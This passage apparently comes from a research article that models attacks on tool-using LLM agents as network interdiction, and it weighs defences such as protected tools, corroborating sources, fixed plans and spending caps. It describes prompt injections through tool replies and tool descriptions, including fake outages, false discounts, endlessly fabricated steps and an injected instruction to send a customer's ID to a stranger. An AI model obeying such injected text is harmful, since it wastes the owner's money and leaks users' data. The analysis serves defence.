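An attacker can also raise the cost of a step without adding steps. OverThink, which Kumar and colleagues published in 2025, plants decoy problems in text that the model retrieves, making the model reason for longer but still give the right answer. Zhou and colleagues reproduced the attack for comparison. Their tasks involved no retrieved text, so they put the decoys in the user's request, which requires different access than corrupting a tool output does.

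The reproduction of OverThink multiplied output tokens by 1.5 to 34. GLM-4.5-Air on BFCL had the largest increase, from 389 tokens to 13,053, but its success rate fell from 89% to 55%. A single response can't exceed 16,384 tokens, so the attack couldn't raise token use as far as the malicious server could. When the decoys were repeated over six tool calls, the largest increase was 104-fold, for Mistral Large, and success rates fell further for several models. These figures come from one reproduction on short tasks, and OverThink may do better in the setting its designers intended.

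Li and Wang (2026), in *Sponge Tool Attack*, also changed the user's request. They kept its meaning but reworded it so that the agent called more tools. Their attacker could send requests to the agent but could not alter its tools or model. They tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-27B, on 1,775 questions from 13 datasets, and counted tool calls instead of tokens.

The attack added an average of 1.0 to 3.3 tool calls, depending on the model, when calls were capped at 15, and 0.9 to 3.6 when they were capped at 40. Unlike the malicious server, it rarely used the additional calls that the higher cap allowed. Accuracy hardly changed across four agent frameworks and two models, falling by at most 2.6 percentage points and once rising slightly. The results are increases in the number of calls, so they do not convert directly into cost inflation factors. They suggest that a reworded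 request alone makes an agent only somewhat wasteful. The malicious server, by contrast, could withhold the result until the agent complied.

### Whether agents believe a false error

A false blockage works only if the agent acts on it. Two studies from 2025 tested related attacks, although neither measured cost. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 65 everyday tasks and a collection of malicious tools. In one attack, a tool returned a made-up error telling the agent to carry out an unrelated harmful action before it could get the tool's result. The agents obeyed in 39% of cases on average, but DeepSeek-V3.1 obeyed in 85% and GPT-5 in 1.3%.

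Another attack in the benchmark is closer to a false blockage. A tool replied that it was no longer available and pointed the agent to a replacement, which then asked for more information than it needed. This succeeded in 54% of cases on average, in 75% with GPT-5 and in 88% with Claude 4 Sonnet. GPT-5 resisted an error message that gave it orders but usually accepted a plain notice that a tool had moved, which is enough for an attacker who only wants to divert the agent. The test did not offer the agent a working alternative to the malicious tools, so it does not show whether an agent that reads that B1 has closed would switch to B2, go to L or check B1 first.

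*More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured task completion on ToolBench for nine models of the GPT-4o generation. When a tool's reply contained text meant to replace the user's instructions, GPT-4o's completion rate fell from 78% to 49%, and the rate for InternLM2.5-7B, a small open model, fell from 65% to 19%. The attack came in the last tool reply of each run, so the agents had little opportunity to take a long detour.

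Xiong and colleagues' tests of recovery from mistakes bear more directly on blocked edges. Each test inserted a faulty tool call into the agent's history and let the agent continue. InternLM2.5-7B's task completion rate fell by 7.5 percentage points after a call to the wrong tool, and by 23 points after a call to the right tool with a wrong value. They suggest that agents spot a wrong tool easily but tend to trust a reply that looks normal, even if it answers the wrong question. GPT-4o's rate fell by only about 2 points in either case.

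This agrees with the CostBench results, in which announced bans did less harm to the models' plans than unannounced price changes. Repeated price changes did more harm. On seven-step tasks, Qian and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the cheapest sequence about 45% of the time without disruption and about 10% of the time after three price changes. For all these models, an attack that causes a visible outage may be one of the easier ones to handle. False discounts could be harder because every tool still appears to work, but none of these studies measured how much they raise an agent's costs.

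### An experiment that would test the prediction

None of these studies compares an agent's costs with a computed interdiction optimum, and possibly nobody has. They also don't cover the strongest models of late 2026. CostBench comes closest, but its bans and price changes follow preset rules and weren't chosen to do the most damage. Large effects are also unlikely in its networks, because a combined tool costs about as much as the separate tools it replaces. Most routes therefore have similar costs, and removing a few edges can't add much.

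The refund example would make a better first test. The experimenter would build its six tools with fixed prices, instruct an agent to finish as cheaply as possible and change only what the agent reads about the tools. All the tools would keep working. For an agent that believes the reports and minimises cost, the theory gives definite predictions:

| Report the agent reads | Predicted realised cost | Predicted cost inflation factor |
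|---|---|---|
| All correct | 2 | 1 |
| A1 is down | 3 | 1.5 |
| A1 and A2 are down | 4 | 2 |
| B1 and B2 are down | 10 | 5 |
| A random pair is down (average) | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| L costs 1 | 10 | 5 |

The last row is the false discount. A further condition would add a fabricated step to B1. The theory makes no prediction for that condition, but running it would compare the two kinds of attack on the same task under the same cap. No existing study makes that comparison.

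For the result to be meaningful, the notices should have the same length in every condition, so that longer text does not add tokens. The experimenter should record tool prices and tokens separately, since only the prices are fixed, and should also report completed and abandoned tasks separately. A tight cost cap would spoil the test, because an agent that the software stops at a cost of 10 would have the same recorded cost as one that took L.

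The experimenter should first run the agent without any attack to learn how often it takes each route, because this can change which edge is best to remove. *Interdiction of a Markovian Evader* (2010) describes a network where the standard calculation picks the wrong edge if the traveller sometimes takes a longer route than necessary. Removing the recommended edge lowers the traveller's average cost, while removing any of four others raises it. The same can happen in the refund example. An agent that picks its look-up tool at random has an average cost of 3, and blocking A3 lowers it to 2.5. The measured route frequencies would therefore give a second prediction to compare with the optimum.

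Real agents may also exceed the predicted costs by making repeated or unnecessary calls. When Qian and colleagues excluded runs with such calls, GPT-5's average excess cost on five-step tasks fell from 0.060 to 0.002, so those runs accounted for nearly all of the excess. An agent that keeps calling a tool it believes to be down would add similar costs to every blockage.

Reliable estimates also require many runs. In one group of eleven runs in *Persistent Billable State*, the standard deviation of the first-call measure was about three times its mean. With that much variation, it takes roughly 240 runs to bring the standard error of an average down to 20% of the mean. Fixed tool prices should vary much less, but a handful of sessions per condition would still be too few.

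The next step would be to test larger sets of tools, some with deliberate backups and some without. Croella and colleagues solved networks of about a hundred nodes in seconds, so the experimenter could compute the worst false blockages exactly and compare them with greedy and random choices of the same size. The experimenter could then measure how often the realised cost exceeds z\*(k) under false blockages, and whether the attacks predicted to be most damaging also raise the agent's costs the most. If so, a defender could use the predicted ranking to choose which tools to guard, even if every predicted cost were too low.

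## Where does the graph model fail when an agent's actions are open-ended?

The agent in the experiment above has a fixed set of tools with fixed prices. Many language-model agents have more freedom, and text from strangers can change which actions an agent believes it can take, what it believes they cost, and even what it is trying to achieve. Each assumption of the interdiction model then fails differently. A larger graph can often fix the failure in principle, but some fixes are much harder than others.

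### Actions that the attacker invents

Suppose an attacker adds a tool, F, to the refund agent's list and describes it as a way to issue refunds with a path length of 0. When the agent calls F, the replies contain instructions for 50 further steps, each of length 1, before the refund goes through, so the actual path length is 50. Removing edges can never push the path length above 10 without making the task fail, and understating an edge's length only leads the agent to a route that already exists. With F, the attacker fabricates new steps and decides how many there are. If there were 5,000, the path length would be 5,000, unless an execution cap stopped the run first.

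For the malicious tool server that Zhou and colleagues studied, the limit on total tokens was the number of turns times the token limit per turn. This limit does not depend on the network of tools, so it is the same for a task with a hundred short alternative routes as for a task with one.

Adding an edge to a network can never lengthen its shortest path, so F does no harm to a planner that knows the true costs. If the first reply listed all 50 steps, a sensible agent would drop F and take A1 and B1 at a total cost of 2. The attack works better when each reply adds one more step and describes it as the last. Carrying on then appears to cost 1, while starting again with A1 costs 2, so the agent carries on, and it faces the same comparison after every reply. Each choice is correct given what the agent has read, but the total cost has no limit. To escape, the agent needs something the shortest-path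 model lacks, such as a rule for distrusting a tool whose estimates keep proving wrong.

An analyst can add F's steps to the graph after seeing them. Before the attack, the graph would have to cover every procedure an attacker might describe. For counting steps, a single chain as long as the execution cap can represent all of these procedures. This fix is easy but nearly useless, because it makes the worst case equal to the cap on every network, and the cap is already in the agent's settings.

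Agents also invent actions that the graph omits, which makes the model err in the other direction. In *Beyond Task Success*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 27 recent models on 191 tasks with a shared set of 27 tools. One task was an audit of 32 receipts. GPT-6.1 Sol combined the receipts into four sheets and finished in 14 calls. GPT-6.1 Terra ran text recognition on each receipt separately and took 50 calls, Kimi-K3.1-Pro took 73 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 85. All four got the right answer. An analyst who drew one edge per receipt would have missed Sol's route. Similarly, an agent that finds B1 and B2 down might write a script that reaches the bank directly, and its path to the refund would then be shorter than the interdiction optimum of 10.

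### Text that costs more the earlier it arrives

The model rereads the conversation at every step, so a reply of b tokens on turn i of n adds b(n − i) input tokens to the total. A reply of 2,000 tokens adds 36,000 on turn 2 of 20 but only 4,000 on turn 18. An attacker who can pad one reply therefore does more harm by padding an early one. Blockages do more harm late, because a detour of one extra call adds at least 50,000 input tokens if the conversation has already reached that length, and perhaps 1,000 at the start.

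Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed and cached. A 90% discount on rereading would narrow the gap, but the reply on turn 2 would still cost the same as 5,400 fresh tokens, compared with 2,200 for the reply on turn 18. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that carry the whole conversation forward unchanged, and found that input tokens dominated the cost even with caching.

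The loss of additivity also undermines the methods for finding shortest paths. Dijkstra's algorithm relies on the shortest route to t through u beginning with the shortest route to u, but here the best way to reach u can depend on what happens after u. Suppose the conversation starts at 1,000 tokens and there are two ways to get the customer's ID. Look-up X takes one call, in which the model writes 100 tokens and receives a reply of 900. Look-up Y takes two calls, and in each the model writes 100 tokens and receives 100. Reaching u takes 1,100 tokens with X (1,000 read and 100 written) and 2,400 with Y. But X leaves a conversation of 2,000 tokens and Y leaves one of 1,400, so every later call uses 600 more tokens after X. In total, X uses 100 fewer tokens than Y if the payment takes two calls, but 500 more if it takes three.

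Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, give an exact rule for such costs. For a stretch A of a run, let n_A be the number of calls, g_A the growth of the input from start to end, and r_A whatever A costs beyond n_A times its starting input length L. If a stretch B follows, the two together cost

$$(n_A+n_B)\,L+r_A+r_B+n_B\,g_A.$$

The last term accounts for B rereading, on each call, everything A left behind. It would be zero in an additive model.

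A richer graph works well here. If short and long conversations have separate nodes, the cost of a call depends only on the node where it starts, and the cost of a path is again the sum of the costs of its calls. If the conversation can reach 200,000 tokens and the analyst rounds lengths to the nearest thousand, each situation needs about 200 nodes. The three nodes of the refund example become about 600, which a computer can handle easily. As in planning from rules, the attacker's budget must then be measured in tools instead of edges.

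Calls that an agent issues together are harder to represent in the graph. In *Beyond Task Success*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra each solved 138 of the 148 routine tasks. Astra averaged 14.7 calls and 331,000 tokens per task, while Terra averaged 18.6 calls but only 224,000 tokens. Terra issued about two calls per round, so it reread the conversation less often. The graph needs a separate edge for every group of calls the agent could issue at once, which means more than four billion edges for 32 independent receipts.

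Some agents come close to additive costs because they are designed to limit the input to each call. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) estimates that, at 500 new tokens per turn, resending the full history takes about 6 times as many input tokens over 100 turns as a fixed budget of 4,000 per turn, and about 13 times as many over 200 turns. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that keeps a short record of each past step in place of the full tool reply. When every call reads about the same amount, the plan that uses the fewest tokens is roughly the one with the fewest calls, and ordinary interdiction applies. However, the agent then depends on its summaries, which may omit a detail it needs later.

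### Agents that take the long way round unprompted

Current models waste many steps even when nobody is attacking them. Liu and colleagues had people build a graph of the facts and intermediate results each task requires, and counted a tool call as effective if it produced something new in that graph or helped a later call do so. On the 43 tasks that required the agent to work out a strategy, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solved 28, but Astra averaged 26.2 calls and Kimi 62.4. No model's share of effective calls exceeded 61% on these tasks, even though the measure covers only successful runs. On one task that GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both solved, each model took two steps that brought new evidence, but Sol took 3 steps in total and DeepSeek took 15.

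Some of the uncredited calls may have been sensible checks, so these shares may overstate the waste. Comparing models on the same tasks avoids that problem. On 105 tasks that both solved, Gemini-4-Argon averaged 16.4 calls and Gemini-3.8-Flash averaged 36.0. Gemini-3.8-Flash therefore made 2.2 times as many calls without any attack, which is more than the 1.5-fold increase the theory predicts when the refund agent loses A1.

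The cost of a task also varies between runs of the same model. Bai and colleagues ran eight models from GPT-5's generation four times on each of 500 coding problems. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much. In the expensive runs, the models repeatedly viewed or edited the same files.

Waste doesn't necessarily make the prediction wrong. An agent that always uses 40% more than the shortest path requires has the same cost inflation factor as a perfect planner, since the 40% cancels out. But waste seems to grow when a task goes badly. Bai and colleagues compared 230 problems that all eight models solved with 100 that all eight failed. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens on the failed problems, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more. A blockage that makes a task look hopeless could therefore increase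 some agents' token use by far more than the detour alone would.

Mai, Bose and colleagues (2023) drop the assumption of a perfect planner in *Tackling Stackelberg Network Interdiction against a Boundedly Rational Adversary*. Their traveller is a criminal and their interdictor a defender, but the same rule for choosing routes can be applied to an agent. The traveller takes a route of cost c with probability proportional to e^(−c/μ). When μ is close to zero, the traveller nearly always takes the cheapest route, and when μ is large, the choice is almost random. With μ = 1, the refund agent's average route cost is 2.43 without an attack, 3.27 if A1 is down and 10 if B1 and B2 are down. The cost inflation factors are therefore about 1.35 and 4.1, compared with 1.5 and 5 for a perfect planner.

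Mai and colleagues also bound the error from treating such a traveller as a perfect one. In terms of costs, the average exceeds the minimum by at most

$$\frac{C+1}{1+\dfrac{N_{\text{best}}}{N_{\text{other}}}\,e^{\alpha/\mu}},$$

where C is the cost of the dearest route, N_best is the number of cheapest routes, N_other is the number of all other routes, and α is the cost difference between the cheapest routes and the next best. The refund example has two cheapest routes and five others, so for μ = 1 the bound is 5.3, although the true excess is 0.43. On any fixed network the bound shrinks to zero as μ does. But e^(α/μ) has to outweigh the number of inferior routes. With one best route and a million worse ones, α/μ must exceed about 14 before the bound becomes much smaller than C. The number of ways to waste time grows exponentially with the length of a run, so for an open-ended agent the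 bound gives almost no assurance.

The same choice rule can produce very bad results, although a loose bound alone doesn't prove that the agent does badly. Suppose the agent can take any number of pointless steps before continuing, with w options for each step and a cost of 1 per step. There are w^r ways to take r pointless steps, each with weight e^(−r/μ), so their total weight is q^r, where q = w·e^(−1/μ). The average number of pointless steps is q/(1 − q). With μ = 0.25, an agent with 10 options takes 0.2 pointless steps on average, and one with 50 takes about 11. With 55 options, q exceeds 1, the average is infinite, and only an execution cap ends the run.

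A perfect planner would ignore all 55. Under this rule, an attacker can do harm by adding useless options, even if none looks attractive. Language models may not behave this way, since a good one can dismiss a whole set of options as irrelevant, and someone would have to measure μ for each model and type of task. The calculations are also harder. For a given attack on a network without loops, Mai and colleagues can average over all the routes by solving one system of linear equations. Finding the best attack is more difficult because the objective can have many local peaks, and their general method guarantees only a local peak.

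### The size of a change to a text

Suppose a status page reads "Payment tools are now available." Changing one letter gives "Payment tools are not available", which removes both B1 and B2 from the agent's plan. Rewriting the whole page without changing its meaning may remove nothing. The number of changed letters is therefore a poor measure of how many edges an attacker has affected.

Other measures have similar problems. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that cutting a coding agent's full task specification down to a plain prose description, a large but harmless change, raised token use by 29.7%, with an increase on every task. Repeated runs with identical text already differed by a factor of 1.34. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the wording of a single tool's messages raised output by a factor of hundreds.

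One could instead measure how unusual the altered text is. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and security filters use it to spot strange inputs. Zhou and colleagues' malicious text had an average perplexity of about 11 to 15, depending on the model that scored it. The highest perplexity among the ordinary tool descriptions was between 39 and 94. By this measure the attack was small, because its wording was ordinary even though its content was harmful.

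Measuring an attack's size by how much it changes the agent's behaviour would rank attacks correctly, but it would make the theory circular, because a budget is supposed to describe what the attacker can do before anyone knows the damage. Such a limit is easy to write down for numbers, for example that no reported price is off by more than 20%, but there is no agreed equivalent for sentences.

The most workable fix is to count sources instead of changes. Each web page, tool or document that an attacker might control counts as one unit of the attacker's budget, and the analyst lists every edge it can affect. A status page that B1 and B2 share then counts as one unit. This works when each source has a narrow role and the software ignores anything outside that role. An agent that reads free text doesn't limit sources in this way, because a weather page can also contain a sentence about payment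 tools. If every source can affect every edge, an attacker with a budget of one can block the whole network, and the model predicts only that the task may fail.

### A different destination

An attacker may not care about the agent's costs. Suppose a look-up tool's reply contains an instruction to send the customer's ID to an outside address and then stop, and the refund agent follows it. The look-up and the message each have a cost of 1, so the total is 2, the same as on a normal day. The cost inflation factor is therefore exactly 1, even though the customer gets no refund and a stranger has their ID.

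Interdiction compares paths to the same destination, but this agent has gone to a different one. A modeler can add the new destination to the graph and assign it a loss, but, as with a robot's collision, the computed optimum then depends mostly on the loss chosen. It is easier to overlook the case where the agent carries out the injected task and then issues the refund, as some agents did in response to the false errors in *MCP Security Bench*. The agent still reaches t by a slightly longer path, and the extra length is unrelated to the harm.

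Another repair is to treat the goal as part of the agent's situation and draw one copy of the graph for each possible goal. CostBench, the travel-planning benchmark, shows that this can work under controlled conditions. In some runs the user's preferences changed midway, such as from one kind of hotel to another. Qian and colleagues could compute the cheapest sequence after each change because they had listed the possible preferences and the tools in advance. These changes altered the cheapest sequence less than tool bans or price changes did, though the models still matched it less often than in undisturbed runs. An attacker who writes a new goal in plain language is not limited to a list, and the analyst cannot draw a copy of the graph for every goal the attacker might write.

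### Every capped run is a finite graph

Defenders of the graph model have a good reply to these objections. A language model has a finite vocabulary and reads a limited number of tokens at a time. If the software also limits the number of turns and the length of each tool reply, only finitely many runs are possible. Every possible conversation can then be a node, with an edge wherever one conversation can lead to another. This graph already includes F's fabricated steps, every injected goal and every altered sentence, and each edge has a definite length in tokens. A worst attack must therefore exist, and an exhaustive search would find it.

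A Markov chain is a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that a language model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens is equivalent to a Markov chain with about T^K states, one for each text that fits in the window. For GPT-3, released in 2020, the chain has about 10^9632 possible transitions. Its training data contained 5 × 10^11 tokens, so training covered only a tiny fraction of the possible transitions. Current models have much longer windows, and the number of digits in the transition count grows in proportion to the window's length.

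Most of those texts are gibberish, but the number of plausible ones is still enormous. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates that about T·b^(K−1) of the texts are plausible language, where b is the typical number of words that could plausibly come next. With b = 10 and GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens, that is more than 10^2000 texts. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, face the same problem with a game tree of whole conversations, and build only a sampled part of it.

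Planners can handle huge graphs by working from short descriptions such as "calling B1 requires the customer's ID", but no comparably short set of rules describes what a language model will do after reading an arbitrary page. The model's weights determine the probabilities of its actions, but the practical way to learn those probabilities is to run the model on that page. A chain of this kind also isn't a shortest-path network, because it describes what the agent is likely to do, which may be far from the shortest path it could take. The graph is finite only because of the cap, and since it contains every text the attacker could write, its worst case may be a run that reaches the cap.

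The true shortest path is also often unknown. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on the open web, reports a score per step instead of comparing the agent's path with the optimum, because nobody knows the smallest number of steps for each task. The human-built graphs in *Beyond Task Success* contain 11,846 nodes, about 62 per task, and Liu and colleagues warn that they can still omit useful exploration. They record which facts support which conclusions, so they don't give the shortest path either.

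Edge lengths are hard to estimate too, particularly when they represent time. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, treat each run as one path through a graph of model calls, tool calls and loops. They measured ten applications, and in five of them tools and other software outside the model accounted for most of the delay or shared the largest part with the model. The slowest component changed with the request, the model and the system's setup, so an edge length measured on one installation may be wrong on another.

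An open-ended agent's token use can be hard to predict even without an attacker. Bai and colleagues asked models to estimate their own token use before starting a coding task. The estimates had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were systematically too low. Ouyang and colleagues trained a separate predictor on completed runs. With GPT-5.4 on coding tasks, its forecast was off by an average of 144,000 tokens before the run and 80,000 when updated during the run. On questions about long documents, the average error before the run was only 4.2% of average token use, probably because the document accounts for most of the tokens. An open-ended agent can therefore be fairly predictable when the task determines most of its token use.

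A useful prediction therefore needs a much smaller graph, in which one node stands for many conversations. The node u in the refund example covers every conversation in which the agent has the customer's ID. Merging these conversations is harmless if the agent acts in roughly the same way in all of them, as it may in normal runs. An attacker looks for exceptions, such as a conversation in which the agent has the ID but now believes that a refund takes 50 more steps. A small graph can therefore match thousands of normal runs and still mispredict the first attacked one. Merging is safer if software outside the model enforces the graph. For example, a frozen task graph fixes the permitted subtasks and their order before the agent reads any untrusted text.

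## Does the difficulty of finding the worst attack protect the agent, and what can a defender guarantee?

No efficient method can find the k most damaging changes on every network, or even guarantee to come close. This protects the agent from some attackers, but most don't need the worst attack. Someone who wants to run up a company's bills may be satisfied with tripling them, and can test an attack by running it. The defender's task is harder, because guaranteeing that no attack of size k can push the cost above some limit requires accounting for every attack of that size. The computational difficulty therefore hinders the defender's proof more than the attacker's search. Defenders can often avoid the problem by changing what the agent is allowed to do.

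### Finding an attack and ruling one out

In the refund example, one shortest-path search is enough to prove that removing B1 and B2 forces a cost of 10. Proving that no two removals can force a cost of 11 requires checking all fifteen pairs or finding an argument that covers them all. Here the three routes that share no edge provide a short argument, but on other networks, such as the road with detours, the same argument gives a limit above the highest cost an attacker can actually force.

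Boggio Tomasaz, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) note in *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* that shortest-path interdiction is in NP because a proposed attack is easy to check. The defender makes the opposite claim, that every attack stays within a limit. Deciding whether that claim is true is coNP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems in coNP, the class of problems where a counterexample is easy to check. Unless NP and coNP are the same, some true guarantees have no short proof.

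A program that always solves the attacker's problem also solves the defender's, so a complete calculation takes equally long for both. Stopping early affects them differently. Suppose a solver works on the refund example with k = 2 and represents each removal by a delay of 30. If it stops after finding the pair A1 and A2, the attacker has a working attack that doubles the agent's cost to 4. The defender knows only that the cost cannot exceed 25, the solver's first upper bound, while the true maximum is 10. A security team that tried attacks greedily and reported 4 as the worst case would be giving a false guarantee.

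Hardness does not protect the agent against some of the most damaging attacks, because the attacker can carry them out without searching for combinations. Examples are a false discount on L and a tool that keeps adding made-up steps.

### When the search slows an attacker

Exact calculation becomes slow as the attacker's budget grows. Lozano and Smith (2017), in *A Backward Sampling Framework for Interdiction Problems with Fortification*, computed the best four edges to protect on ten grids of about 900 nodes, which required solving the attacker's problem many times. The full calculation took 27 seconds on average against an attacker with a budget of five and 241 seconds against a budget of seven. With a budget of ten, it finished within four hours on only two of the ten grids. An attacker with a large budget may therefore have to settle for a rough search.

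An outsider may also not know which tools the agent has. *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* (2018) describes a model in which the interdictor attacks repeatedly and learns about the network by watching the evader, including the exact costs of the edges the evader used in each round. One measure of the interdictor's progress is regret, the total damage it has missed compared with an interdictor who knew the whole network from the start.

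The refund example shows how briefly this may protect the agent. Suppose an attacker with a budget of two watches one normal run and then always blocks every route it has seen. It sees A1 and B1, blocks both, and learns about A2 and B2. If it next blocks A1 and A2, the agent uses A3. Now only B1 and B2 together block every known route, so the attacker blocks them and forces the agent onto L. The agent's costs over the four rounds are 2, 3, 4 and 10, so the attacker's regret reaches 21 and stays there.

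Trials can be expensive too. There are 161,700 ways to choose three tools out of a hundred. If each choice takes ten runs to average out the noise and each run costs one cent, trying them all costs about $16,000. But an attacker who only blocks steps in the agent's current plan needs far fewer trials. If plans have at most four steps, there are at most 85 cases to try, including the one where nothing is blocked, so the search costs at most $8.50. Where the trials take place matters more than their price. An attacker with a copy of the agent can do all 850 runs in private, but one who can only test the live agent has to expose hundreds of false outage notices to the agent's owner.

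### Choosing which tools to protect

Fortification means making some edges immune before the attack. For a tool, this could mean that the agent ignores web pages about the tool's status and instead checks it through a channel the attacker can't alter. The table gives the highest cost that real or false blockages can force on the refund agent.

| Protected | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
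| nothing | 3 | 10 | no route |
| A1 | 2 | 10 | no route |
| B1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| L | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| A1 and B1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A1 is the single most vital edge, but protecting it does not reduce the damage from an attacker with a budget of two. Protecting B1 lowers that damage from 10 to 4, even though blocking B1 alone does no harm. A defender therefore has to decide which budget to prepare for.

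The last row requires no search. If the defender protects every edge of one route, that route stays open whatever the attacker's budget, so the agent's shortest path is never longer than that route. Protecting a whole route takes a lot of work when the plan is long, but it avoids the coNP-complete question.

With fewer protections, choosing the best ones is a three-move game, which operations researchers call a defender-attacker-defender problem. The defender protects a set W of at most q edges, the attacker removes a set S of at most k others, and the planner takes the shortest remaining path:

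$$\min_{|W|\le q}\ \ \max_{\substack{|S|\le k\\ S\cap W=\varnothing}}\ \ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}(S)}\ \sum_{e\in P}c_e.$$

Boggio Tomasaz and colleagues proved that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when every protection costs the same but attacks have different costs, which puts it one level above ordinary interdiction in the polynomial hierarchy. Their proof uses a chain of stages, each with a short route and a longer one. The defender protects some of the short routes, and the attacker then chooses which of the others to break. The attacker's choice is like packing the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit, after the defender has removed some of the items. Attack costs represent the items' weights, which can differ, so the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who is limited only to k edges.

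Lozano and Smith's method picks a set of edges to protect, then looks for the best attack on the rest. It searches for that attack using a growing sample of the planner's routes, much as Israeli and Wood's decomposition does. It can stop searching as soon as it finds an attack that does at least as much damage as the best defence found so far would allow. Any better defence must protect at least one of that attack's targets, so the method adds this as a rule and picks a new set of edges to protect that obeys every rule so far.

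In the refund example with one protection and k = 2, two rules are enough to find the best defence. With nothing protected, attacking B1 and B2 raises the cost to 10, so any defence that guarantees less than 10 must protect B1 or B2. With B1 protected, attacking A1 and A2 raises the cost to 4, so any defence that guarantees less than 4 must protect A1 or A2. One protection can't satisfy both rules, so 4 is the best possible guarantee. With two protections, protecting A1 and B1 satisfies both rules and keeps the cost at 2.

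In *An Exact Method for Fortification Games*, Leitner, Ljubić and colleagues (2021) use each attack to calculate a lower limit on the damage under every possible defence. The limit holds because protecting one of an attack's targets can't shorten the resulting shortest path by more than the delay the attack adds at that target. Software can combine many such limits in a single optimisation problem. They tested the method on the road networks of Washington, Rhode Island and New Jersey, with three to seven protected edges and attackers who could hit three to five. It solved 159 of 162 problems within four hours each. With three protections and three attacks, problems on the 9,559-node Washington network took under ten seconds on average.

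The New Jersey network has 330,386 nodes, far more than most tool catalogues. A defender who knows the network and expects a small attack can therefore often obtain an exact guarantee, despite the theorems. This guarantee covers only blockages. A false discount can still draw the agent to L, even if the agent knows that A1 and B1 work. To guard against discounts, the defender has to protect the prices of the expensive options, for instance by taking them from a signed price list. Where that isn't possible, the defender can reject any price outside a fixed range around its usual value. The factor-ab bound then limits the damage, and the defender doesn't have to search for the worst attack.

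### Asking more than one source

An agent can also require r sources to agree before it drops an action. If each source reports on only one tool, an attacker who corrupts k sources can block at most k/r tools, rounded down, so the agent's cost is at most

$$z^*\!\left(\lfloor k/r\rfloor\right).$$

With r = 2, an attacker who corrupts two sources can raise the refund agent's cost only to 3, instead of 10. Blocking both B1 and B2 takes four corrupted sources. The rule works only if the sources are independent. Two websites that copy the same feed are effectively one source. If the same two status pages cover all the payment tools, corrupting those two pages blocks both B1 and B2.

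A stricter rule for dropping tools makes real outages easier to hide. If each tool has n sources and the agent drops it when at least r of them report a failure, faking an outage takes r corrupted sources and hiding a real one takes n − r + 1. With three sources and r = 3, one corrupted source can hide a failure, so the agent wastes a call on a broken tool. With r = 2, both attacks take two corrupted sources. Using the median of the reported prices gives similar protection against false prices. If one of three sources reports a price of 1 for L and the others report 10, the median is 10 and the false discount has no effect.

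The agent must also read the sources separately. If one language model reads all three in the same conversation, a malicious page can include an instruction to ignore the other two. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a pattern in which a separate model without harmful tools reads each document, and ordinary code combines the answers so that a few bad ones can't corrupt the result. A corrupted page can then change only the answer taken from that page.

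### Plans made before the agent reads

Protection and corroboration both assume that the analyst knows the agent's possible actions, so the defender of an open-ended agent first has to limit what those actions can be. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent writes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data, and text it reads later can't add a call. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends checking the plan against security rules and then keeping it unchanged during the run. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) went further with an agent that writes a whole program in advance, including calls to models that may read untrusted text but can't use tools.

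A program can include fallbacks. The refund agent's program might try A1, A2 and A3 in turn, then B1 and B2, and use L if any stage fails completely. Suppose a failed call adds 1 to the length of a run and the agent never has to undo a step. The longest successful run then consists of two failed look-ups, A3, two failed payments and L, so no outage can push the length of a successful run above 17. A fabricated tool such as F, which keeps reporting that one more step is needed, can't enter the program after it starts.

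An attacker can still do harm when the plan is fixed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that plans to read a calendar and email the day's schedule to the user's boss. Text in the calendar can change the content of that email, though it can't make the assistant send another. A corrupted look-up could give the refund agent another customer's ID, and the planned refund would go to the wrong person at the normal cost. A huge reply is also still expensive if a model has to read it.

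Timing also matters, because an agent usually reads its tools' descriptions before it plans. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks in which one tool's description contains an instruction to call a different tool first. The agent may follow the instruction without using the tool whose description contains it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, these attacks still had high success rates against several existing defences when about 40% of the tools had poisoned descriptions.

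The Tool-Guard defence checks that each proposed tool call is relevant to the task and that its arguments come from the request or earlier results. If a call fails the check, Tool-Guard moves that tool to a separate list. From then on, it asks the planner for each next step twice, showing it one list at a time, so descriptions on one list can't influence the use of tools on the other. This comes closer to meeting the assumption that each source affects only its own edges, which must hold if the attacker's budget is measured by the number of sources. Tool-Guard reduced the attacks' success to a negligible level and used about 1.5 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. However, the agent still replans during the task, so isolation alone doesn't bound its total cost.

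### Caps on spending

An execution cap limits how much any attack can make the agent execute on any network, so the defender doesn't have to find the worst attack. But the cap is hard to set. A cap of 5 stops F early but also stops the refund agent from using L when both payment tools are down. The agent needs a cap of at least 10, the interdiction optimum for k = 2, to finish despite any two blockages. Protecting the right tool can make a much lower cap practical. If the defender protects B1, a cap of 4 is enough, though an attacker who combines a blockage with invented steps can still make the agent reach it.

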